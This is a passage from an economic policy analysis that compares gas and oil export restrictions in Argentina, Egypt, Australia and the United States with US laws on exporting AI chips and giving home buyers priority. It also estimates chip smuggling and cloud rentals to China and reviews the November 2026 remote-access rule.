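Rental prices swing so much that a fall after a law took effect would be very weak evidence that the law caused it. H100 rents fell towards $2 an hour in the earlier slump and reached $1.70 in October 2025, both times with no priority law in force. Tunguz matched jumps in the B200's price to releases of major AI models, and in the spring 2026 jump the price more than doubled in six weeks. A generous estimate of a law's effect would assume that priority over countries of concern raised the supply of compute to American customers by the full 6 per cent in the example, and that nobody abroad could rent any of it. With an elasticity of demand of 0.5, rental prices would then fall by about 11 per cent, and the price jump after a single model release could hide a fall of that size.

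The choice of price index also affects estimates of a law's effect. In mid-October 2026, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Someone who compared an advertised price from before a law with a transaction price from after it would find a 22 per cent fall even if neither measure had changed.

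A better test would compare prices in American and foreign data centres at the same time, for the same chip and contract length. If a priority law works, the American price should fall relative to the foreign price and stay lower, by more than differences in electricity costs and taxes can explain. Economists used the same kind of comparison to separate the effect of the crude export ban from that of the pipeline shortage.

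The effect on waiting times should appear earlier and be easier to see. It could be tracked by comparing the time between order and delivery for American and foreign buyers of the same chip, and by measuring the share of new chips that goes to American buyers other than the largest cloud companies. Nvidia has the order data, and the Bureau of Industry and Security can ask for the parts that support a certificate, but neither publishes the data. If American waiting times shortened while that share stayed the same, the law would have moved the large cloud companies up the queue but not the start-ups.

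## Do export restrictions reduce investment in energy, and would they in chips?

Fuel stays cheap at home only as long as companies keep drilling. An export restriction can discourage drilling by lowering the price companies expect and by adding a risk that the government will cut off their exports after they have invested. The energy record is mixed. Gas output in Argentina and Egypt fell so far that both countries went from exporting gas to importing it, while Western Australia attracted some of the world's largest gas projects under a policy that reserved some gas for the home market.

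### How a restriction slows drilling

If a gas field costs $1 billion to develop and then earns a steady profit for ten years, an investor who wants a 10 per cent return needs a profit of about $163 million a year. If there is also a 5 per cent chance each year that the government halts exports for good and the profit stops, the investor needs about $205 million in every year that exports continue, which is 26 per cent more. The investor would therefore not develop a field that would earn $180 million a year, even if the government never actually halts exports.

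The lower price has a more direct effect, which depends on how much gas has to stay at home:

*average price = world price − reserved share × price wedge*

If gas sells for $10 abroad and $6 at home, a producer who must sell 15 per cent at home averages $9.40, while one who must sell everything at home gets $6.

Output hardly changes at first, because existing wells keep pumping. *Quantity restrictions and price discounts on Russian oil* (2022) models a related case, in which importing countries force a discount on Russian crude. The discount mostly moves profit from Russia to its customers, if Russia agrees to sell at the lower price. Investment falls only in the long run.

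How quickly a cut in drilling reduces output depends on how fast existing wells decline. A conventional gas field past its peak often loses 5 to 8 per cent of its output a year. At 7 per cent, a country that stopped drilling entirely would produce 93 per cent as much after one year, 70 per cent after five and less than half after ten. A shale well usually loses more than half its output in its first year, so shale production falls much sooner after drilling is cut.

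### Argentina and Egypt

Argentina's government froze gas prices in pesos during the economic collapse of January 2002. The peso then lost about two-thirds of its value, so producers soon earned roughly a third as many dollars for the same gas. Cheap gas encouraged consumption, and from 2004 the government curbed exports, mainly to Chile, to keep enough gas at home.

Argentina's gas output peaked at roughly 46 billion cubic metres in 2006, according to Stratfor's *Argentina* (2012). By early 2012 output was 10 per cent lower and demand 4 per cent higher. According to the EIA, output fell every year from 2006 to 2014, and Argentina was a net importer by 2008. Imports met 23 per cent of its consumption in 2015. The government had kept the price of local gas down and ended up paying several times as much for foreign gas.

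Many Argentines blamed particular companies, above all Repsol, the Spanish owner of the oil company YPF, for failing to invest. Barril and Navajas (2011), in *What drove down natural gas production in Argentina*, tested this by comparing changes in output across all the country's producing areas between 2004 and 2009. Once they accounted for each area's past production or reserves, the company running the area made no significant difference. They attributed the decline to weak incentives in fields that were already ageing.

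That result helps rule out bad management, but it can't separate the effect of the price freeze from that of the export curbs, since both applied to the whole country at once. The later recovery suggests that low prices were a large part of the problem. In 2013 the government began paying companies $7.50 per million British thermal units for extra output, well above the usual domestic price, and in 2015 production rose for the first time in nine years. Shale drilling, which the higher price helped to fund, had also improved by then.

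Egypt went through something similar with much larger export plants, two LNG terminals on the Mediterranean coast that began shipping in 2005. The state bought gas from many foreign producers at around $2.65 per million British thermal units and sold it cheaply to power stations and households, whose demand kept growing. In 2008 the government stopped approving new export contracts, and it later diverted gas from the LNG plants to the home market. By 2013 it owed foreign oil companies more than $6 billion in overdue payments.

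Egyptian gas output fell by about a third, from around 60 billion cubic metres in 2009 to around 40 billion in 2016. One LNG plant stopped at the end of 2012 and the other almost stopped in 2014. In April 2015 Egypt began importing LNG. The government then offered better prices for gas from new fields. The Italian company Eni found the giant Zohr field in August 2015 and had it producing within two and a half years. Egypt was exporting again by 2019, but output later fell and it returned to importing LNG in 2024.

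It is hard to attribute the fall in Egyptian gas investment to export restrictions. The 2011 revolution would have frightened investors anyway, and the government's unpaid bills probably did more damage than any export rule. But both the unpaid bills and the diversion of export cargoes to the home market happened because the government had promised more cheap gas than it could pay for.

### Western Australia

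Western Australia's 15 per cent reservation has been in place since 2006, and companies have invested heavily under it. Chevron and its partners approved the Gorgon project in 2009 and Wheatstone in 2011, and spent more than $80 billion on the two. Woodside approved Scarborough in 2021. The state now accounts for about two-thirds of Australia's LNG exports, according to The Straits Times' *Australian Parliament passes government plan to reserve 20% of LNG* (2026).

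Prices took a long time to respond. They rose sharply between 2006 and 2010, as cheap contracts from the North West Shelf ended and the new projects were still years from producing. After Gorgon and Wheatstone began supplying the local market, spot prices fell to around A$2 a gigajoule in 2020. In mid-2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up gas prices worldwide, buyers in the west paid about A$5 or A$6, while prices in eastern Australia sometimes exceeded A$30. By 2024 western prices had risen again and buyers were worried about shortages.

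The price gap with the east is the best evidence that the reservation benefits consumers, but the comparison is imperfect because the west has far more gas per person and no pipeline connects the two markets.

The investment record also needs qualifying. The 15 per cent applies over the life of a project, so exporters can supply less in the early years. A state parliamentary inquiry reported in 2024 that they had so far delivered only about 8 per cent, roughly half the stated obligation. In 2008 the Japanese company Inpex decided to pipe gas from its Ichthys field, off the state's north coast, some 890 kilometres to a plant in Darwin, in the Northern Territory. Delays over a site on the Western Australian coast were the more obvious reason, but the reservation can't have made the state more attractive.

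Western Australia has kept its 15 per cent gas reservation for two decades, but it loosened a stricter rule for onshore gas after four years. In 2020 the state barred most new onshore projects from exporting. Developers complained that the local market was too small to pay for new fields, and in 2024 the government let them export 20 per cent of their gas until the end of 2030.

### Eastern Australia and the new federal scheme

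In eastern Australia, companies built gas export plants before the government introduced export controls. They approved three LNG plants at Gladstone, in Queensland, in 2010 and 2011. When exports began around the start of 2015, domestic buyers had to compete with buyers in Asia, and contract prices more than doubled from A$3 or A$4 a gigajoule. In 2017 the federal government gave itself the power to limit exports in any year when it expected a shortage. It never used the power, because exporters agreed to offer spare gas at home first. In December 2022 it capped the price of wholesale gas at A$12 a gigajoule.

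Senex Energy accepted a complete export ban that it knew about before bidding, but suspended investment over a price cap introduced after it had made its plans. In 2017 Queensland offered a block of land on condition that the winner sell all of its gas in Australia. Senex took it, developed the Atlas field there and was producing by 2019. When the price cap took effect in 2022, Senex suspended an expansion worth about A$1 billion, and went ahead only after the government had exempted it.

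Parliament passed a permanent scheme on 27 November 2026. In the May draft, as Hedge (2026), in *Australia's domestic gas reservation*, explains, every LNG exporter would have had to supply gas equal to 20 per cent of its exports from July 2027. An exporter that ships 100 units would therefore sell 20 at home, or a sixth of the total. The final law is milder:

- The 20 per cent is now a ceiling, and the energy regulator will calculate how much the market needs, plus a 10 per cent buffer, according to MacroBusiness' *Gas reservation arrives, FFS* (2026).
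- Exporters can apply for licences from January 2027, but the duty to supply starts only in January 2028, according to Enerdata's *Australia greenlights a domestic gas reservation scheme* (2026).
- Western Australia is exempt.
- Export contracts signed before 22 December 2025 keep their protection.

The government also agreed to limit the resources minister's power to change the reserved share after lobbying by the gas industry, according to The Queenslander's *Gas lobby gets its wish as Labor changes reserve scheme* (2026). Protecting old contracts and limiting the minister's power both reduce the chance of a later surprise, the risk that raised the required profit by a quarter in the example above.

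The price effect remains. Three federal ministers say in *Securing more affordable gas for Australians* (King, Bowen and Ayres, 2026) that the scheme could add up to 200 petajoules a year to domestic supply, against forecast shortfalls of up to 140. They want the home market to be "always modestly oversupplied." A permanent surplus lowers the price for everyone who sells into that market, including smaller producers with no export income to make up the loss. Kevin Gallagher, chief executive of the gas company Santos, warned that the policy would "kill investment in new supply," though he later softened his tone, according to The Nightly's *Federal gas reservation policy watered down after sector uproar*. Santos has an interest in the outcome because it runs one of the Gladstone plants, and nobody can test the claim before 2028.

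### American drillers under the crude ban

American oil production grew by nearly 80 per cent between January 2010 and April 2015, despite a US ban on crude exports that covered all of a producer's output. Producers drilled because oil sold for about $100 a barrel for much of that time, and a discount of a few dollars was small by comparison.

*The U.S. Shale Oil Boom, the Oil Export Ban, and the Economy*, by Çakir Melek, Plante and Yücel, uses a general equilibrium model, which tracks how a change in one market spreads through the whole economy. The model has two regions, the United States and the rest of the world, and three grades of crude that refiners can only partly substitute for each other. Drillers, refiners and households all respond to prices. When the researchers added a rise in light oil production like the shale boom, the model reproduced the actual fall in light oil prices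 and the collapse in light oil imports. They could then run it with and without the ban.

In the model, the ban constrained exports only from 2013 to 2015. It did the most harm in refining, where artificially cheap light oil led American refineries to process more than was efficient. Its effects on fuel prices and GDP were negligible. A 2018 version, *Resource Booms and the Macroeconomy*, estimates that the shale boom raised US GDP by 1 per cent from 2010 to 2015, so the ban's effect was small compared with the boom's.

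A model like this can miss investments that companies put off because they feared the ban would constrain them more in future. Still, its result fits the EIA's estimate that repeal would add only 3 or 4 per cent to output even if oil proved abundant. Production figures alone are a misleading guide to the effect of repeal. After Congress repealed the ban in December 2015, output kept falling until the following autumn because the world price had collapsed.

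### What separates these cases

| Case | Did companies know the rule before investing? | Share kept at home | Did the government cap the home price? | Output afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, gas, from 2002 | No | Rose until exports almost ended | Yes | Fell every year from 2006 to 2014 |
| Egypt, gas, from 2008 | Partly | Rose until exports almost ended | Yes, through the state's buying price | Fell by a third from 2009 to 2016 |
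| Western Australia, from 2006 | Yes | 15%, and less in practice | No | Grew, with several huge projects |
| Eastern Australia, 2017 to 2025 | No | No fixed share | From December 2022, with exemptions | Export plants kept running; at least one expansion stalled |
| US crude, 2010 to 2015 | Yes | All crude, but no refined fuel | No, not since 1981 | Grew by nearly 80% |

The price cap is the feature most closely associated with falling output. Both countries that held the price far below the world level for years lost their exports. The size of the reserved share matters less by itself, since American drillers expanded even though they had to keep all their crude at home. The effect depends on the share multiplied by the gap between the world price and the domestic price. Western Australia reserved a small share and the gap was sometimes large, while the United States reserved everything but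 the gap was usually small, so producers in both places kept most of the world price.

Advance notice seems to matter too, although the evidence is thinner and comes mostly from Western Australia and Senex. We can't conclude much from five cases, because Argentina and Egypt were also in political and financial trouble, and Western Australia had enormous untouched gas fields within reach of Japan.

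### American law, Asian factories

When Argentina discouraged drilling, it lost domestic gas production, whereas a US law that discouraged investment in AI chips would mostly affect factories in Taiwan and South Korea. TSMC began making Nvidia's Blackwell processors in Arizona in October 2025, but it still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging.

The manufacturers decide how much to build. TSMC said in January 2026 that it would invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year. Nvidia influences those decisions by promising to buy. Its supply and capacity commitments, mostly for memory and manufacturing, rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, according to Nvidia (2026). They reached $390 billion a quarter later, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia had committed only $8 billion to its own buildings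 and equipment.

Nvidia's promises to buy from its suppliers work much like the long-term contracts that pay for LNG plants, whose builders rarely start until customers have agreed to take most of the output for many years. If a chip law led Nvidia to expect lower sales, it would promise to buy less, and TSMC and SK Hynix would build less. Some of the agreements let Nvidia cancel or reschedule before it places firm orders, so it could cut back fairly quickly.

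Foundries can switch customers more easily than gas producers can. An Argentine gas field can serve only the markets its pipelines reach, whereas TSMC also makes processors for Apple, AMD and many others, and can sell them capacity that Nvidia gives up, as long as demand holds. That should soften any effect of export restrictions on TSMC's investment.

The effect would also take longer to appear in chips. Without new investment, a gas field's output shrinks, but a chip factory can keep producing at the same rate for years. If a law discouraged investment in chips, output would therefore keep growing, but more slowly, and the lost growth would be hard to prove. Nvidia had scheduled about 96 per cent of its July commitments for the period up to January 2029, so most of the effect of a law passed now would come after that.

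### How much revenue each law would put at risk

Nvidia counts its sales by the location of its direct customers' headquarters. The annual figures come from edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, and the latest figures come from Nvidia's July filing.

| Customers' headquarters | Year to January 2024 | Year to January 2025 | Year to January 2026 | Quarter to 26 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 59% | 69% | 62% |
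| Taiwan | 24% | 18% | 20% | 28% |
| China, including Hong Kong | 20% | 19% | 9% | 8% |
| Everywhere else | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| Total revenue | $61 billion | $130 billion | $216 billion | $96 billion |

The Chinese share for the year to January 2025 is higher here than the 13 per cent Nvidia reported by billing address, because Chinese companies also buy through other countries. The Taiwanese share consists largely of sales to manufacturers that build servers for others, often American cloud companies. The 1 per cent for "everywhere else" understates how much Europe, Japan and the Gulf buy, because their buyers mostly go through American or Taiwanese server makers.

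In the July quarter, licensed H200s, the chips covered by the January 2026 rule, brought in less than 1 per cent of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. The House version of the GAIN AI Act would have applied to buyers with headquarters in countries of concern, so it would have put some Chinese revenue at risk. The amount was less than the $7.9 billion total, which includes gaming chips and other products outside the bill.

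A law that put Americans ahead of every foreign buyer would expose far more sales. If all the Taiwanese customers' servers ended up in the United States, the exposed sales would be the $9.2 billion from China and everywhere else, about 10 per cent of revenue. If none did, the exposed sales would be $36.1 billion, or 38 per cent. The higher figure may still be too low if the law depended on where chips are installed, because American customers also install chips abroad.

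A home-priority law that worked as its drafters described would cost Nvidia much less than the value of the sales it put at risk. During a shortage, an American would buy the chip that a foreign buyer would have had, at the same price, so Nvidia would lose nothing. In a glut, no American buyer would be waiting, so the seller could pass the home-priority test and export the chip. Argentina's rules and the crude ban, by contrast, kept goods at home whether or not anyone there wanted them at the world price.

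There are two exceptions. The backlog clause of the GAIN AI Act could have left a maker with chips that it couldn't sell to China even though American buyers didn't want them. Under an outright ban, such as the one in the AI OVERWATCH Act, Nvidia would lose any blocked sales it couldn't replace, which in a glut could be nearly all of them.

### Research budgets and unit costs

Nvidia is currently a weak example for opponents of chip controls, who often argue that export revenue pays for research and that losing it would hurt the American companies the controls are meant to help. In the July quarter its gross margin was 75 per cent and its operating income was $63.7 billion. Losing all $7.9 billion from Chinese customers, and replacing none of it, would have reduced its gross profit by about $5.9 billion. Losing the full $36.1 billion would have cut operating income to about $37 billion, still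 more than four times what it spent on research, sales and administration combined. It returned $25.7 billion to shareholders that quarter.

Nvidia expects its margin to slip a little, to 71 to 72 per cent next quarter, but its growth matters more. In August it forecast that revenue would rise 70 per cent in its next fiscal year, and warned of memory shortages, according to Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (2026). At that pace, about two months of growth would make up for losing 8 per cent of its sales.

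Nvidia's smaller rivals have less room to absorb lost exports. AMD spent about a quarter of its 2024 revenue on research and had a gross margin of about half. China accounted for 24 per cent of its sales that year, so losing all of them would have removed gross profit equal to nearly half its research budget. Most of those sales were probably ordinary computer processors and other products that no AI chip law would cover, but a rule that has little effect on Nvidia could still make it harder for a competitor to catch up.

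The other common argument is that lost sales raise the design cost per chip, because designing a chip costs the same whether the company sells one or a million. Suppose a design costs $10 billion and the chip sells five million copies, or $2,000 apiece. If the company loses 8 per cent of its sales, the design cost per chip rises to $2,174. The increase is less than 1 per cent of the price of a $30,000 chip. Lost sales would matter much more for a product that sold in the tens of thousands, such as a start-up's first processor.

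### Chips lose value while they wait

If exports stop for two years and the oil price stays the same, a driller who leaves a barrel in the ground and discounts the future at 10 per cent a year loses about 17 per cent of its value. A finished chip stored for two years has to compete with newer ones. If its price falls by 30 per cent a year, a figure assumed for illustration, its owner loses about 60 per cent of its value at the same discount rate. Cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years, while a gas field can produce for decades.

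A shortage can reverse this for a while. Rental prices for the H100 and H200 rose during 2026 although both chips were at least a generation old, so a seller with unsold H200s and permission to offer them to Americans might have gained by waiting. But sellers have to invest before they know whether there will be a shortage.

Nvidia has twice taken losses when policy changed after it had committed to production, though neither loss was large for the company. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and for materials it had agreed to buy. Officials granted some licences that August, but sales under them came to only about $60 million. In the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, Nvidia wrote off another $0.4 billion on the H200, mainly because the Chinese government was restricting purchases.

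The 25 per cent tariff on licensed H200s is easier to plan for. Nvidia says it has been unable to pass any of the cost on to its Chinese customers and doesn't expect to, so the tariff comes out of its own profit, much as Argentina's export tax came out of the driller's. On a chip that earned the company's average margin, the tariff would take a third of the gross profit and leave 50 cents per dollar of sales, so the sale would still be worth making. Because Nvidia knows the rate, it can decide beforehand how many chips to build for China.

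American chip rules look better for investment than the energy restrictions on price, but they seem to give companies less notice of changes. No current or proposed law caps what Nvidia can charge at home, whereas domestic price caps did the most damage in Argentina and Egypt. But the rules on sales to China have changed several times since 2025, often after companies had placed their orders. This is a risk for TSMC and SK Hynix, because a factory started today won't produce chips for several years. For now demand has outweighed that risk. Nvidia raised its supply commitments by $111 billion in the quarter to October, even though its forecast for the next quarter assumed no sales of data-centre chips to China.

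## How do restricted fuels and chips reach foreign users anyway?

Chinese companies will keep using Nvidia's chips even if Nvidia sells them none directly. Some buy smuggled chips, and others rent chips in Malaysia or the United States. Oil also left the United States throughout the ban on crude exports, nearly all of it legally.

Restricted goods get past a rule in four main ways:

- Sellers export a processed or altered form that the rule exempts.
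- Officials approve an exception or a swap.
- Middlemen buy the good legally and resell it through a third country.
- Foreign customers use the good from abroad without moving it.

Almost all the oil that left the country under the crude ban left as exempt products or under approved exceptions. Chinese users have obtained compute in all four ways.

### Exempt products

While the ban on crude exports was in force, American exports of refined fuels and other petroleum liquids grew from a little over 1 million barrels a day in 2005 to more than 4 million in 2015. Exports of diesel and similar fuels rose from about 140,000 barrels a day to 1.2 million. By 2015 the country exported about nine barrels of refined fuels and other petroleum liquids for every barrel of crude, so the ban could not keep pump prices below the world level.

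The ban doesn't explain all of that growth. Some of the exports were propane and other liquids that come mostly from gas wells. Americans were also burning less fuel than in 2005, while Latin American buyers wanted more. Exports of these products kept growing after the ban was repealed and passed 5 million barrels a day by 2018.

How much oil could leave also depended on what officials counted as refined. Condensate is a very light oil that comes up with natural gas, and the ban treated it as crude unless it had gone through a distillation tower. Early in 2014, BIS told two companies, Pioneer Natural Resources and Enterprise Products Partners, that their simple field equipment met this condition, so they could export the result as a petroleum product. The private rulings became public in June. BHP Billiton then decided to export processed condensate without asking for its own ruling. On 30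 December, still without a vote in Congress, BIS published guidance on how much processing was enough.

Nvidia did something similar with the H20, which was slow enough to fall below the US performance limits. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's launch in 2024 and April 2025, when the US restricted it, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Epoch estimates that these chips had as much processing power as about 220,000 of Nvidia's H100s.

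### Approved exceptions and swaps

The largest exception to the crude ban was for Canada. In 1985 the Reagan administration allowed exports of crude for use there, and the shale boom later raised them from about 40,000 barrels a day in 2010 to about 430,000 in 2015, more than nine-tenths of all American crude exports. Some of that oil went to Irving Oil's refinery in New Brunswick, which sells much of its gasoline in New England, so some American crude left under the exception and came back as fuel.

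Alaska's exception shows that companies don't always use the permission they get. Congress separately restricted exports of oil from the trans-Alaska pipeline in 1973 and lifted that restriction in 1995. Exports to Asia began the next year but never took more than about 7 per cent of the North Slope's output. They stopped in 2000, soon after BP bought West Coast refineries that could use the oil.

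In August 2015, four months before Congress repealed the crude export ban, the Commerce Department agreed to let Mexico's state oil company, Pemex, swap heavy Mexican crude for light American crude. Pemex had asked for up to 100,000 barrels a day. The swap suited American refiners built for heavy oil, and it took no oil from the home market overall.

The main official exception for chips is the January 2026 rule on the H200. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress, estimates that the rule could allow exports of up to one million chips. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so the rule could have let China import more compute than smugglers probably delivered in all the years to 2025. China's import limits kept actual sales far lower.

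### Resale through third countries

Crude is hard to smuggle because it's worth little for its weight. At $100 a barrel, it sells for about 70 cents a kilogram. A server with eight H100s weighs roughly 130 kilograms and costs around $300,000, or more than $2,000 a kilogram.

Traders smuggle motor fuel out of countries that keep it much cheaper than their neighbours do. For years, traders carried Nigeria's subsidised petrol into Benin and other nearby countries. After the government ended the subsidy in mid-2023 and the price roughly tripled, recorded consumption fell from about 67 million litres a day to under 50 million. Nigerians also drove less at the higher price, so the decline in smuggling accounts for only part of the drop.

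Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch estimated the total in two ways.

For one side of the estimate, Epoch added up the chips allegedly diverted during export, using indictments and press investigations, and got nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that figure to account for claims that might be false or exaggerated and raised it to account for undetected cases. Its central guess is that about a quarter of diverted compute is detected, a rate based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The adjusted total is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

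The other estimate starts with the black market in China, where reselling the chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the estimated number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). It then added an allowance for companies that bypass dealers, which brought the total to about 700,000 chips.

Two cases account for roughly nine-tenths of the chips on the allegation list. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company, though the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If most of the roughly 50,000 missing processors turned out to be outside China,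 the estimate based on diversion would fall considerably.

Two other groups have published estimates:

| Estimate, in H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | Starts from the CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

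The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. The newsletter ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch used CNAS's method for the black-market part of its estimate, so the three estimates agree partly because they share assumptions.

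Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Two countries' customs records often differ for innocent reasons, such as how each classifies a machine, but a sixfold gap is large. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that works from public records, also identified direct purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes as a likely route.

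High prices help explain why the trade persists, though smuggled chips were not always the expensive option. In three of the deals on Epoch's list, Chinese buyers paid about $50,000 for each H100-equivalent. They had paid about $80,000 for the same processing power in legal H20s. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the H20 has a lot of fast memory, which makes it better at running finished models than its processing score suggests. By November 2026 the black-market price of a rack of B300s, a newer and much faster chip, had risen to $2.8 million, according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

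Prosecutors tend to act only after restricted chips have shipped. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical proposal for authorising chips over 5G networks, describes two Californian cases. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two people with shipping Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia, allegedly starting in October 2022, the month the controls began. In October 2026 agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer over servers worth more than $300 million that allegedly took a similar route. By comparison, about $1 billion of restricted chips reportedly reached China in the three months to July 2025. In both cases, investigators worked backwards from shipping and payment records.

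### Renting a chip that stays where it is

Renting compute has no close counterpart in oil. A foreign company can pay an American refinery to process crude, but somebody still has to ship the gasoline, and customs officers can count it. A foreign company that rents chips in Virginia can train a model on them and send it to Beijing as a file, without shipping anything through customs.

US export law long allowed a cloud company to rent chips to a Chinese customer even if it could not legally ship them to that customer. In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not an export, and it repeated the view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

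Chinese companies have used chips in other countries. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rented Nvidia chips in the United States from the cloud company Oracle, according to TweakTown's *Loophole*, which cites The Information. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asia. A year later, The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix was running Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, according to Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026).

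Rentals are harder to measure than smuggling. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) calculated an upper limit on Chinese rentals. She started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers sold from 2022 to 2025, then subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and capacity that American AI developers had reserved. That left about 9 million that anyone could rent. For the lower limit, she added up the deals that journalists had reported, which came to 670,000.

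King thinks the real number is near the lower limit, if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk estimated about one million. Cloud companies could work out the figure from their billing records, but as far as King knows they don't share it with the public or the government. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access at one million H100-equivalents this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast appeared before the November rule.

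Epoch's numbers imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. Smuggling adds about 660,000 and rental 670,000 to one million, for a rough total of 2.5 to 2.9 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives 2.7 million. On the central estimates, more than half of Chinese companies' compute was smuggled or rented from foreign owners.

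### What a leak costs under each aim

King puts American cloud companies' total at about 16 million H100-equivalents, so the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would have added about 4 per cent if they had all gone to those companies. In China, they made up about a third of the total. A home-priority law that leaked this much would still deliver most of what it promised to home buyers, but the same leakage would let the target of a denial control increase its compute by about half.

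Some leaks don't hurt home buyers. American refiners had little use for extra condensate, so they lost almost nothing when it was exported, and the Mexican swap gave them oil they preferred. But when a control is meant to deny compute to a rival, a leaked chip does harm even if no American wanted it, because the rival still gains the compute.

A control meant to deny access can still have some effect when it leaks. Smuggled chips arrive late and without the maker's support, and customers who rent compute can lose access overnight. King judges that the limits on chip sales are working on the whole, because she expects China to own less than 5 per cent as much compute as the United States in 2026.

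A home-priority law that counts exported chips would not count compute rented to foreign customers, because rented chips, unlike smuggled ones, never leave the country. Suppose a law steers 90 of every 100 chips to American cloud companies, and they rent 30 of those to customers abroad. Official records would list 90 chips at home, but Americans would be using only 60.

The January rule lets a seller ship China up to half as much H200 capacity as it has shipped to users in the United States. An American cloud company appears to count as a US user no matter who rents its chips. If so, for every two H200s that Oracle installs in Virginia and rents to a Chinese company, Nvidia may ship one more to China.

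### The November 2026 rule

BIS set out to close part of the rental route with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bureau had spent the summer mapping how Chinese companies legally rented chips overseas, after Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, drew attention to the practice.

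The broader of the rule's two main parts applies to data centres worldwide. A company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that the data centre receiving them will provide significant compute to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, which is about 750 H100s or a little over 300 of the newer B200s. The clusters that developers rent to train leading models are much larger.

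The limit also applies to groups of data centres that operate as one over a network. According to Morrison Foerster, an operator that starts serving Chinese customers only after the chips arrive also needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. BIS will judge applications case by case, so the rule could be nearly a ban or fairly loose. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos and products for users, which may matter a great deal to ByteDance.

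The narrower part requires a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. An early version also listed Norway and South Africa, according to *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (황, 2026), a Korean report that cites The Information. American companies are excluded only if the exporter files reports. BIS can add countries to the list, and it has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing under US export law.

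A smaller change in the rule affects Chinese companies that order chips through subsidiaries or front companies abroad. It gives them fewer ways to show that their designs fall outside the controls. In June, Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim had asked BIS to stop foundries such as TSMC from making custom AI chips for these companies, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026).

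The rule is just over two weeks old, and nobody knows how much renting by Chinese companies it will stop. Its effect depends largely on whether operators can find out who owns their customers, since the worldwide control covers only what a company knows. Nvidia has told its overseas cloud partners to meet a 51 per cent quota for non-Chinese customers, according to Downing. If the other 49 per cent could all go to Chinese companies, a large data centre that met the quota would still need a licence from Washington.

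Politics inside the administration may also affect enforcement. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce Department regulation. According to the same Korean report, which cites Axios, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had held up a smuggling crackdown that Trump had ordered. House Democrats have asked Lutnick for records on whether anyone halted the Megaspeed investigation. The Justice and Commerce departments say Commerce opened the case in 2024 and Justice later took the lead, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

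### Location checks and cloud bills

Location checks would help most against smuggling. By December 2025, Nvidia had built software that can verify a chip's location, according to a Reuters report listed in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). The Chip Security Act, expected in this year's defence bill, would make tracking or inventory monitoring compulsory for exported chips. Location checks could have exposed 50,000 missing processors in weeks instead of years. They would not have flagged the chips that Speedmatrix ran for Alibaba, because those chips were at the location listed in their paperwork.

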